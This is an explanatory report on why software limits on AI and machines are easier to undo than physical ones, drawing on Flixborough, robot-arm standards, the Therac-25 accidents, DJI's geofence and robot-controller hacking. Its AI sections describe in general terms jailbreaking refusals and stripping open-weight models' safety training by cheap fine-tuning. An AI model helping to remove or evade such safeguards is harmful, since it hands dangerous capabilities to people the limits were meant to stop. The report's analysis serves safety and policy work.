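# Why software limits on AI capability are easier to undo than physical limits

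## What a limit is and how its durability can be judged

A robot arm can be safe to stand beside because it is too light to injure anyone or because its program makes it move slowly. Two such arms may behave alike in ordinary use. But someone who wants more from the machine can make the slow arm dangerous by changing a setting, even from another building if the arm is on a network, whereas making the light arm dangerous requires fitting heavier parts and stronger motors in person.

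Each arm has a capability limit, which here means anything that keeps a system from doing something, whether lack of ability, a refusal or lack of access. The two limits differ in durability, which is how much money, skill, access and time it takes to undo them. The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI system is software, and so are most of the limits developers place on it. Chemical engineers faced an older form of the same problem fifty years ago, and their vocabulary still works well.

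### Removing a hazard or controlling it

On 1 June 1974 an explosion wrecked the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in the east of England. It killed 28 workers and injured another 36 on the site, according to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator. Two months earlier, staff had found a crack in a reactor that was leaking cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. They removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a bypass pipe, doing only limited calculations and no pressure test. On 1 June the pipe ruptured, and a cloud of cyclohexane escaped and ignited.

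Trevor Kletz, who advised the chemical company ICI on safety, was more interested in the cyclohexane than in the obvious lesson about the pipe. He contributed to a government enquiry after the disaster and, according to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, blamed the scale of the explosion on an inefficient process that needed a large stock of hazardous material. Kletz's 1991 conference paper *Inherently Safer Plants* explains that only a little of the raw material reacted on each pass, so the plant kept recirculating the rest and held a great deal of hot liquid under pressure, above its normal boiling point. Any leak would turn to vapour and spray.

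Until then, according to NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, the usual answer to a hazard was better procedures, more safety interlocks and better emergency response. Kletz proposed changing the process so that there was less to control. He summed up the idea in the title of a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, quote his principle as "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment". They accept that the badly engineered bypass was the principal cause of the disaster. But with less cyclohexane in the plant, or with the liquid below its boiling point, the same broken pipe would have done much less harm, even though the people who fitted it got it wrong.

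Engineers sort safeguards into four classes. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) illustrates them with a lawn mower, whose hazard is the spinning blade. An inherent safeguard removes the hazard or reduces it until the consequences are tolerable. A string trimmer, for example, cuts grass without a blade. A passive safeguard leaves the hazard in place but puts a fixed barrier in the way, such as the mower's deck. An active safeguard must detect a condition and respond to it, like the switch that disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle. A procedural safeguard is a rule that people must follow, such as wearing steel-toed shoes to mow the lawn.

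Hendershot ranks them in that order for reliability, but warns that the order usually holds, not always. The ranking was made for accidents, but it also applies fairly well to deliberate tampering, because an inherent feature is so basic to the design that it "cannot be changed or defeated without changing the process", as he wrote in CEP (2012), a magazine for chemical engineers. Passive protection lacks that property. Kletz's example is fire insulation, which works without anyone switching it on but can fall off, or be removed for maintenance and never put back.

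The light arm's low weight is an inherent safeguard against a hard blow. The slow arm needs an active safeguard, a controller that reads its speed and holds it down. Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, a set of MIT lecture slides, warns that when computers are introduced, engineers may defeat or omit the physical interlocks that used to block a dangerous step, and programmers may not understand the devices their code replaces.

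Engineers qualify the idea of inherent safety in two ways. First, a design is inherently safer only with respect to a named hazard, so a robot arm too light to bruise anyone is still dangerous if it holds a scalpel. Second, some products are useful because of the same property that makes them hazardous. Hendershot's example is gasoline, which can't be made nonflammable because its purpose is to burn. Much of what people want to limit in AI is similar, since the skill used to find and repair security flaws can also be used to find and exploit them.

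### The parts of an AI system

The AI models discussed here are neural networks. A trained network is for practical purposes a very large file of numbers, called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. Training repeatedly adjusts them on examples until the outputs improve. Developers do not write the model's abilities as lines of code, so nobody can point to the line that holds a particular skill.

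Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, uses vast amounts of data. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. They might fine-tune it to answer like a helpful assistant, or to refuse requests for help with weapons. The refusal behavior is stored in the same file of weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who can change the weights can change that behavior by fine-tuning the model again.

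A model on its own only turns an input into an output. People build software around it, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, a memory and repeated attempts at a task. The model and this software together form an AI system, which can do things the model alone cannot. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that access to a calculator improves a model's performance in mathematics.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, copy and change. "Open source" also implies the release of such things as training data and code. A closed model's weights stay on computers run by the developer or a company it trusts, and users send requests over the internet. According to the November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), open-weight models lagged closed ones by less than a year, and the gap was shrinking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global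 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the lag tends to be only several months. A limit that fails on open-weight models therefore fails to restrict abilities that were at the frontier quite recently.

### Cannot, declines, no access

Suppose someone asks an AI system how to make a poison and gets nothing useful. This can happen in three quite different ways, and people call all of them limits.

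The model may be unable to do the task because it never learned the chemistry or is too small to put the steps together. This is the closest AI equivalent of the light arm. A user who tries to coax an answer from the model will get a wrong or vague one.

The model may instead output a refusal. It contains the chemistry knowledge, but fine-tuning has made a refusal the likely output for requests of this kind. Users sometimes get around refusals just by wording the request cleverly, which is called jailbreaking.

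A user may instead lack access because the company hosting the model has closed their account, reserves the most capable version for vetted customers, or runs a filter that stops the request before it reaches the model. Access limits can also restrict the model itself, as when a developer runs it without an internet connection. None of these limits changes the model's weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, complain that debates about releasing AI conflate how capable a system may become with who may obtain the capability. The distinction is useful, but refusals fit neither side of it, because the model has the capability and the user has access to the model.

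From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a model is unable to do something or refuses to do it, and developers have an interest in describing refusal as inability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who argue that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper", and a little further fine-tuning on a relevant task revives the ability. This suggests that if a skill comes back after far less training than it would take to teach it from nothing, the model had it all along. A claim that a model cannot do something is therefore only as reliable as the effort made to get the model to do it, which is known as elicitation.

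### Five questions to ask of any limit

Comparing a mechanical part with a trained refusal requires a common standard. The rest of this report uses its own, which draws on the engineers and AI researchers above, though none of them sets it out in this form.

1. Must someone be physically present to undo the limit?
2. What does undoing it cost?
3. Can one success be copied to every other unit?
4. Does undoing it leave a trace?
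5. Does the limit bound the harmful quantity itself, or only something related to it?

The need to be physically present helps protect the light arm, since anyone who wants to rebuild it must get into the room with tools and time, and the owner can lock the door. Software limits require presence only where engineers have deliberately added that requirement, for instance with a key switch inside the cabinet. With open weights, presence offers little protection, because anyone who wants to remove the limit already has the file on their own computer.

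Undoing a limit can take skill, access and time as well as money, and the limit's durability should be judged by the least demanding method known. Every estimate is provisional, because someone may find an easier method next month, and a published method cannot be withdrawn. Refusals can be very cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite a case in which researchers undid the safety training of a large open-weight model for under $200 of computing. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which for now concentrates this risk among well-resourced actors.

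A limit's durability also depends on what people gain by undoing it, as well as on how hard it is to undo. Leveson observes that operators are less likely to deliberately bypass a protection system when it lets them get back to work quickly. People will try to undo a limit that gets in their way every day more often than one they hardly notice.

The gap between the two arms becomes very large when the work of undoing a limit can be copied. Suppose undoing a limit costs *c* on one unit. If every unit needs the same work, undoing it on *N* units costs *N* × *c*. If one success can be copied at a price *d*, the total is *c* + *N* × *d*, and for a file *d* is close to nothing. With invented figures, $200 of work on each of 1,000 arms costs $200,000, while $200 spent once on a model and shared among 1,000 people costs 20 cents each, plus the download. Tse and colleagues also note that a single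 modification can put a model with compromised safeguards into a large number of hands. Instructions for rebuilding an arm can spread too, and they lower the skill needed, but each reader must still buy the parts and do the work. The cost to undo a limit therefore needs two figures, one for a single copy and one for all of them.

Copying can also help the defender. A company that hosts a model can repair a safeguard once for every user, while a maker of robot arms cannot do the same with a steel part. The company loses this advantage when it publishes the weights. As Tse and colleagues note, a fix then reaches only the downstream developers who adopt it, and the release cannot be undone.

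People can respond to the removal of a limit only if they can detect it. An inspector can see that a heavier motor has been installed. A company that hosts a model can monitor usage, investigate unusual activity and revoke accounts, and Toh and Jain argue that it can detect even an attempt to strip safeguards through its own fine-tuning service. They add that the company can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. Comparing an altered copy with the original would immediately reveal the change, but nobody is in a position to make the person who altered it allow the comparison. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models cannot know when such alterations occur.

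Judging a limit also requires knowing what it bounds. At Flixborough the harmful quantity was the energy in the cyclohexane, and a smaller stock would have bounded it directly, whatever caused the leak. Low mass comes close to doing the same for a robot arm, because it bounds the energy of a blow at a given speed. A limit can also be very hard to remove but bound the wrong thing, in which case people get round it without removing it. Regulators have used the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a stand-in for what the model can do. Toh and Jain call that measure coarse and say that its link to capability drifts as training methods grow more efficient, so they would use it only to set the minimum level of control for a model. Nobody has a unit for the help an AI model could give a poisoner that is as stable as the energy in a tonne of cyclohexane.

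## How mass, motor power and mechanical stops bound a robot

The harm a moving robot arm can do in a collision depends largely on its kinetic energy, which engineers measure in joules (J) and can calculate from the arm's mass and speed.

### The energy in a moving arm

Suppose a motor pushes an arm of mass *m* from rest with a steady force *F* over a distance *s*. The arm accelerates at *a* = *F*/*m* and reaches a speed *v*, where *v*² = 2*as*. The motor's work is force times distance, so *Fs* = *mas* = ½*mv*², which is the arm's kinetic energy, *E*. Whatever stops the arm must absorb all of this energy.

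An arm with 4 kg of moving mass has 0.5 J of kinetic energy at 0.5 m/s and 8 J at 2 m/s. A 40 kg arm has 5 J and 80 J at the same speeds. Kinetic energy is proportional to mass but increases with the square of speed, so the lighter arm at 2 m/s has more energy than the heavier arm at 0.5 m/s. Low mass therefore doesn't fully limit an arm's energy if a program can raise its speed.

The motor and gears can limit how fast a robot moves. As an electric motor turns, it generates a voltage that opposes the supply, and it stops gaining speed when the two are nearly equal. A gearbox then divides that speed by a fixed ratio. If a motor tops out at 3,000 turns a minute and drives a joint through a 100:1 gearbox, the joint cannot exceed 30 turns a minute, and a hand half a metre away cannot exceed about 1.6 m/s. A 630:1 gearbox would lower the hand's limit to about 0.25 m/s. When several joints turn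 together, their speeds can add up, so the designer has to work out the limit for the whole arm. The motor's power also limits how quickly the arm gains energy. A motor that delivers at most *P* watts can add at most *P* × *t* joules in *t* seconds, so a 10-watt motor needs at least 0.8 seconds to put 8 J into the 4 kg arm.

Many motor drives set their speed or current limit in firmware, which makes it a software limit even if the drive sits in a sealed metal box. Limiting motor power also doesn't limit the energy that gravity can add. A 4 kg arm that drops half a metre gains about 20 J. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. It reports that manufacturers must now make sure the arm holds a safe position if the power fails.

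### A blow and a squeeze

When an arm hits someone, only part of its energy goes into their body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive how much, using a simple model that also underlies the international limits on robot contact. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, *m* and *h*, with a spring between them to represent the flesh. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is *mv*/(*m* + *h*). Subtracting the kinetic energy at that moment from the energy at the start leaves the energy stored in the flesh:

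ΔE = ½ × *mh*/(*m* + *h*) × *v*²

The mass *h* is the part of the body that effectively takes part in the collision. The standard puts it at 2 kg for a forearm, which can swing away, and 75 kg for the thigh of a standing person, who can't easily get out of the way. Putting those figures into the formula, and treating each arm as a single lump, gives:

| Arm and speed | Energy carried | Energy into a free forearm | Energy into a thigh |
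|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg at 0.5 m/s | 0.5 J | 0.17 J | 0.47 J |
| 4 kg at 2 m/s | 8 J | 2.7 J | 7.6 J |
| 40 kg at 0.5 m/s | 5 J | 0.24 J | 3.3 J |
| 40 kg at 2 m/s | 80 J | 3.8 J | 52 J |

At the same speed, the heavy arm delivers only about 40% more energy than the light one to a free forearm, because either arm knocks the forearm aside. If the forearm is pinned to a wall, its mass *h* is effectively infinite and all of the arm's energy goes into the flesh, 80 J from the heavy arm and 8 J from the light one. So low mass protects people most when they have no room to recoil, but high speed is dangerous in both cases.

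The same model gives a speed limit. Flesh that has stiffness *k* and can tolerate a force *F* can store *F*²/2*k* of energy, and the arm must not deliver more. With an invented tolerable force of 100 newtons (N), about the weight of a 10 kg sack, and an invented stiffness of 40 N per millimetre, the light arm may move at up to 0.43 m/s near a free forearm and the heavy arm at up to 0.36 m/s. If the forearm might be pinned, the limits fall to 0.25 m/s for the light arm and 0.08 m/s for the heavy one.

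Limiting the energy of an impact doesn't prevent clamping, because the motor may keep pushing afterwards. A 4 kg arm moving at one centimetre per second carries only 0.0002 J, yet it can crush a hand against a table if its motor is strong enough. Preventing this requires a limit on force. The force at the hand is the joint's turning force divided by the distance from the joint, and a gearbox that divides speed by some ratio multiplies turning force by the same ratio, apart from friction. The 630:1 gearbox that made the arm slow also made it about six times stronger than the 100:1 gearbox did. A designer who wants to limit both impact and clamping therefore needs a weak motor as well as a low gear.

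### How much contact the standard allows

The second part of ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers complete robot installations, including contact between people and robots. The contact limits apply to power and force limiting, a way of working in which the person and the robot may touch. Such installations usually have no safety fences, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

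Annex M of the 2025 edition gives force and pressure limits for each region of the body. Zanella and colleagues trace them mainly to a University of Mainz study that measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain at 29 places on the body. The annex limits pressure as well as force because the same force does more damage when applied to a smaller area. The Mainz researchers pressed slowly, so their results apply directly to clamping. For contacts that last less than half a second, the permitted force and pressure are at least double the clamping values.

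These numbers are not final. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains that the earlier limits came partly from a literature search and estimated factors, which researchers can now check against impact tests on people. The safety institute of the German accident insurers has sent the results to the standards committees for the next revision.

Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) note in *New standards for industrial robots* that 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag, is below the onset of pain for every part of the body that the Mainz researchers studied. A different ISO committee has been more cautious in its draft for machinery in general, *Safety of machinery* (2025). The draft would allow 22 N for clamping and 44 N for a blow if the contact can happen any number of times. If the contact can happen to the same person at most once a day, it would allow 43 N and 120 N, with some risk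 of bruising. It allows no contact above the shoulders. The draft is not in force, and ISO referred it back to the committee after a vote that closed in September 2025.

### Mechanical stops

A mechanical stop is a solid part, often with a rubber buffer, that blocks a joint from moving past a set angle. An arm with stops on its base joint cannot swing into the aisle behind it, whatever the controller commands. Within its permitted range, the arm can still hit a person as hard as it could without the stops.

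The stop must be strong enough to absorb the arm's kinetic energy, plus the work the motor does if it keeps driving while the buffer compresses. Bringing the 4 kg arm to rest from 2 m/s over one centimetre takes an average force of 800 N, and the 40 kg arm takes 8,000 N. Stops usually sit close to the joint, where the arm has less distance to slow down, so the force on the bolts is higher still. The designer has to size the stop for the fastest the arm can move, whatever speed the current program uses. A stop sized for a slow program may shear off under a faster one, so the stop also depends on the motor and gears to limit the arm's speed.

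A joint limit in the controller looks much the same from outside as a mechanical stop. A sensor measures the joint's angle, the program compares it with a stored number, and the motor brakes before the arm reaches the limit. Every step has to work, so the arm can move past the limit if the sensor has slipped by 20 degrees or someone has changed the stored number.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, which covers the robot itself, has separate clauses for mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based and dynamic limiting. An electro-mechanical limit might be a switch that cuts the motor's power when the arm trips it. A dynamic limit changes while the robot works, for example by shrinking the permitted space when a person comes near. Hartmann and colleagues read the new vocabulary as a sign of a possible shift from physical stops to limits that software monitors. Software limits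 are attractive because an engineer can redraw the boundary for each new job and the arm can slow down smoothly before reaching it. Unlike a steel block, a software boundary depends on stored numbers, so the 2025 edition has rules for protecting them, such as checksums, which reveal whether a setting has changed.

Many robots have both, with the software boundary a few degrees inside the stop. In normal work the arm never touches the steel.

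### Class I and Class II

Until 2025, manufacturers had to meet the same requirements for the safety-related controls of every industrial robot, whatever its size. Part 1 of the new edition splits robots into two classes. A Class I robot must meet three conditions:

- its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less, not counting the tool or whatever it is carrying;
- its tool moves at 250 millimetres per second or less;
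- it can press with no more than 50 N.

Any robot that fails one of the Class I criteria is Class II. IBF Solutions describes Class I as meant for "very weak robots" and expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II.

The way the manufacturer has to establish these figures matters for durability. Ferraro and colleagues explain that the class depends on the most the arm can do, regardless of any limits imposed by the robot's controls or safety functions. An arm that could reach 1 m/s is in Class II even if its software holds it to 0.25 m/s. Testers measure the force by having the arm press downward and sideways, as it would on a trapped hand.

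In return, the maker of a Class I robot may use less reliable safety functions. Engineers grade these by Performance Level, from a (lowest) to e, according to how rarely they fail dangerously. Class II robots need level d. One accepted way to meet that is a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 260 years of continuous running. Class I robots need only level b, which a single channel with no self-monitoring can reach, even though one broken component may then disable the function. The committee can tolerate this because the arm can deliver little energy or power even if the controls fail completely. A 10 kg mass moving at 0.25 m/s has 0.31 J of kinetic energy, and pushing with 50 N at that speed takes 12.5 W.

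Even so, the 50 N figure is debatable. A Class I robot pressing with its full force would exceed both clamping limits in the machinery draft. Ferraro and colleagues also found that the final draft of the robot standard gave two contact areas for the force test, 0.5 and 1 square centimetre, and asked for clarification. Over the smaller area, 50 N comes to 100 N per square centimetre, which they say is also below the onset of pain.

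The class describes only the robot without a tool. If the arm carries a spike with a tip of one square millimetre, the same 50 N becomes 5,000 N per square centimetre. When the tool is the hazard, a weak arm does not make up for poor controls. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that if a gripper's stopping function reaches level c but depends on a robot stop at level b, and the exact failure rates are unknown, the combination counts as level b at best. Some high-risk jobs require level c or more. The class also does not cover homes or schools, because the standard applies only to workplaces where the public has no access and the people near the robot are working adults.

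The new edition has had legal weight in the European Union since 7 September 2026. According to IBF Solutions, a manufacturer who follows it can presume that the robot meets those safety requirements of the Machinery Directive that the standard covers.

### Replacing the program

Suppose the owner wipes the controller and installs a different program, perhaps an AI model that turns camera images directly into motor commands. The new program might be careless, or someone might have written it to hurt people. A true Class I arm still can't hit any harder than before. The gears cap its speed, the motor has the same maximum force, and the stops are still bolted on. The designer worked out these bounds without assuming anything about the program, so nobody has to inspect the new one to know that they hold.

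The new program may have removed the speed monitoring, force sensing and software joint limits. These remain only if they run on separate equipment that the program cannot alter. The next section covers how well such arrangements withstand an attack on the controller.

Zanella and colleagues review a method that falls partway between a software limit and a physical one. It puts a "virtual energy tank" between the controller and the robot, which is software that keeps track of how much energy the controller may still spend. Once the tank is empty, the controller can add no more energy. The method works even with controllers that learn by trial and error, because the tank is kept outside the part that learns. The energy limit would therefore remain if someone swapped one AI model for another, but replacing all the software would delete it. If the engineer starts the tank with far more energy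 than the task requires, the robot can also release a dangerous amount in a short burst without emptying it.

Physical bounds have a different gap, because a weak arm, like the light arm that holds a scalpel, can still do harm without striking or squeezing. *Changes to ISO 10218* (Taczała, 2025), a commentary by a product manager at the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric, lists dispensing and mixing samples in pharmaceutical laboratories among the likely jobs for Class I robots. Such a robot could do harm by mixing the wrong two liquids, which takes very little force.

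### What the limits cost in usefulness

Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot would trivially satisfy the safety standards if its owner kept it switched off. A Class I robot is less restricted than that, but still slow. It takes at least four seconds to move a part one metre, while an arm travelling at 2 m/s takes half a second.

A robot arm that must not press too hard on a trapped hand can't lift much either. The arm's weight adds to the motor's force when it presses down and opposes that force when it lifts. A 4 kg arm stretched out horizontally, for example, exerts about 20 N at its tip from its weight alone. If the total downward force must stay within 50 N, the motor may contribute 30 N. When the arm lifts, 20 N of that holds up the arm, leaving 10 N, enough for a gripper and workpiece of about 1 kg together. Balancing the arm with springs or a counterweight would raise this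 to 5 kg at most.

Taczała expects Class I robots to handle test tubes, assemble small electronics, sort light products and teach students. He rules them out for many processes in car making, metalworking and furniture manufacturing. His employer sells industrial robots, so it has some interest in customers wanting stronger ones, but the arithmetic supports his conclusion.

Designers can somewhat increase the permitted speed of robots outside Class I that work within the contact limits. A lighter arm may move faster while transferring the same energy to the body. Padding also helps. Where pressure is the binding limit, Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the contact area from one to two square centimetres doubles the permitted speed. Neither measure helps a Class I robot, whose limits are fixed numbers. A factory that needs to move car doors has to buy a stronger robot and protect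 the people around it another way, usually with a fence or safety functions in the controller.

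## The same kind of limit built in hardware and in software

The fairest way to compare hardware and software limits is to find one function built both ways. Engineers rarely leave both versions in use, but two models of radiotherapy machine from the 1980s are a near example.

### Two radiotherapy machines with the same bug

The Therac-20 and the Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of high-energy electrons. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian state-owned company, built the Therac-20 with a French partner and the Therac-25 on its own. Leveson and Turner pieced together the history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

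Each machine had two treatment modes. For shallow tumours it used a narrow electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours the electrons struck a target and produced X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened them out. The filter absorbs so much that the Therac-25's X-ray mode needed about 100 times the electron current of its electron mode. The main danger was that the machine would fire this stronger beam with no target or filter in the way.

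The Therac-20 was an older French machine with a computer added for convenience. It kept the original's mechanical interlocks, and separate circuits monitored the spreading of the beam and could stop the beam from turning on. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. The magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable. Three small switches sent the turntable's position to the computer, and the program checked the position before it turned on the beam.

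AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill.

| Clinic | Date | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia | June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
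| Hamilton, Ontario | July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| Yakima, Washington | December 1985 | Unknown, probably lower | Chronic skin ulcer, later repaired |
| Tyler, Texas | March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
| Tyler, Texas | April 1986 | Up to about 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington | January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April, already terminally ill |

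The doses are rough, because the same fault produced very different amounts of radiation when clinics simulated it on different machines.

More is known about the accidents at Tyler, because the hospital's physicist worked out how to reproduce them. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within the roughly eight seconds the machine needed to set its bending magnets. The program looked for edits only during the first part of that time, so one routine moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. At the first accident, the machine paused after firing and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also displayed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 prescribed, because the overdose had saturated the dose sensors. The operator pressed the key to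 proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the machine fired again.

The Therac-20's program contained the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, went looking for it after he heard about the Tyler accidents. Fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 had been tripping for as long as the centre had owned it, sometimes three times a week when a new class of students started, then not at all for months. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of edits triggered the bug that had killed two people in Texas, and that this blew the fuses. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance.

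The hardware had also hidden the bug. The code seemed to have worked for years, partly because of the circuits around it, so nobody at AECL had reason to suspect it. In its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, AECL left remaining programming errors out of the calculation, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

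Repairing the software one fault at a time did not prevent further accidents. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch, changed the switches and the code that read them, and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Three months later, a machine with those changes burned a patient at Yakima. The second Yakima accident came from a different bug from the one at Tyler. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not zero. Each pass through a setup routine added one to the counter, but it could only hold numbers up to 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The accident happened when the operator pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment.

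A consultant recommended a separate sensor for the turntable in September 1985, after the Hamilton accident, but AECL did not announce one until February 1987, after the sixth overdose. In the meantime, a clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. AECL's interim remedy after the Tyler accidents was also physical. AECL told clinics to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the contacts open. The final repairs included many software changes, but they also added hardware that stopped the beam after a single unsafe pulse, whatever the program did. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that the agency could not be certain that all the software problems had been found, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe.

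Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on software alone. They also blame poor programming practices, unrealistic risk estimates and managers who failed to follow up reports. A better company might have caught the bugs, but the Therac-20 also had the Tyler bug, and its patients were safe even though no one had caught it.

In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on the case, Leveson (2017) reports that software still often replaces hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapons, and often controls the hardware backups that remain. She had also reviewed newer safety-critical systems that let operators switch off alarms without any sign that the alarms were off, so the next person on shift could not know.

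### A drone's weight and a drone's map

Small drones offer a looser comparison because their hardware and software limits restrict different things. Low weight limits how hard a drone can hit something, while a geofence, a boundary set in software, limits where it can fly. Both help protect people and aircraft, but the geofence has proved much easier to remove.

Aviation rules in the United States and the European Union are more lenient towards drones that weigh less than 250 g, and American hobbyists don't have to register them. A 250 g drone flying at 15 m/s has 28 J of kinetic energy, against 101 J for a 900 g drone at the same speed. The lighter drone can still hurt someone, since 28 J is more than three times the energy of the previous section's 4 kg robot arm moving at 2 m/s. A software update can't make the drone heavier, though it might make it faster, within what its motors and propellers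 allow. Its owner could tape on extra weight, but would have to do that by hand to each drone.

DJI, the Chinese company that leads the world drone market, introduced its geofence in 2013. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas (Fortune, 2015). According to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, a drone inside a restricted zone would not take off, and one that flew up to the boundary slowed down and hovered. A pilot who had permission from the authorities still had to apply to DJI for an unlocking licence and wait for someone there to review the application.

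DJI ended this in the United States on 13 January 2025, when its no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", in which the app displays an alert and the pilot decides what to do (DJI, 2025). Owners get the change by connecting the app to the internet and clicking "Update". DJI had begun making the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier, saying that it would give pilots "more freedom to fly" (DJI, 2024).

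So the geofence disappeared because the company that built it changed its mind. Nobody had to break it, and each owner only had to download an update.

No law required DJI to keep the geofence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Popular Science that it does not require drone makers to use geofencing and that pilots are responsible for getting authorization. DJI makes the same point. It also complains, reasonably, that the geofence's map did not always match the FAA's and that waiting for a licence could delay rescue crews. DJI says the geofence was an educational tool never meant for enforcement, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that it could stop a drone from taking off.

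Nobody has settled whether the change made flying more dangerous. DJI said there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe but gave no figures. Brendan Schulman, its former head of global policy, said there was "substantial evidence" over the years that geofencing had contributed to safety. He warned that the change could have an enormous impact on pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

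Commentators often cited a collision on 8 January 2025, when a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles and forced the pilot to land. The collision is weak evidence against the new policy, because the policy took effect five days later. AOPA, an American pilots' association, noted that the geofence might have been irrelevant anyway, since the aircraft seems to have stayed outside the area under temporary flight restrictions.

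The collision better illustrates what a weight limit leaves out. The drone reportedly weighed under 250 g, according to Tom's Guide's *DJI will stop restricting its drones from flying over sensitive areas*. An aircraft flying at 70 m/s hits a hovering 250 g drone with about 610 J of energy, and nearly all of the impact speed comes from the aircraft. The weight limit comes much closer to capping the impact energy for someone standing on the ground.

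Unlike a drone's weight, a geofence can change with place and time. In 2015 DJI was working with a company called AirMap to add temporary restrictions, such as those over a stadium during a match, and to lift them afterwards. This flexibility made the geofence useful, but it also made it easy to withdraw, because DJI can edit the map from its offices.

### Safety settings on a robot controller

Speed and force limits that run on separate equipment still apply after a robot's program changes, but whether they also withstand an attack depends on how separate that equipment is. In the older arrangement, hardwired logic, the wiring sets the rule. Opening a gate breaks a circuit and the motors lose power, and changing the rule means rewiring the cabinet. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, describes a gradual shift from such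 wiring to software, which is more flexible but which an attacker may be able to reach over a network.

They tested this on a robot from a major manufacturer and found flaws that let them take complete control of its computers remotely. They used these flaws to carry out some of the attacks they had already devised for robots in general, which include bypassing safety measures and making the arm less precise.

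Also in 2017, the security firm IOActive found nearly 50 flaws in robots from six makers. One attack targeted the safety settings of a Universal Robots arm, which is a cobot, a robot designed to work near people without a fence. SecurityWeek reported that a remote attacker could change these settings and might physically harm people nearby, and Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot* reported that the researchers had disabled them. Universal Robots had not yet fixed the flaws, though another maker, Rethink Robotics, appeared to have fixed its own.

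These were demonstrations from nine years ago. Makers have had time to fix those particular flaws, and the 2025 robot standard requires them to protect safety settings. The standard's checksums are good at detecting accidental changes. They offer less protection against an attacker who can change a setting and calculate a matching checksum, unless the check relies on a secret the attacker doesn't have.

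Such an attack cannot make a Class I arm any stronger, so it matters most on arms whose motors can exceed the contact limits.

Preparing such an attack is moderately expensive, but the attacker pays only once. Quarta and colleagues note that some makers let anyone download the controller's software, and that one maker's simulator shares most of its code with the real controller. An attacker who wants to practise on a real robot could buy a second-hand arm with an outdated controller for $13,000 to $28,950. After that, the same method should work on every controller that still has the flaw. Factories are often slow to install fixes because an update can require stopping production and may introduce new bugs.

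The attacker also needs access to the robot. Quarta and colleagues searched two public indexes of internet-connected devices for about two weeks and found 28 industrial robots with an exposed file-transfer service. They looked only for robots from the largest manufacturers and only for that one service, so the true number of exposed robots was probably higher. At least one robot allowed access without a password.

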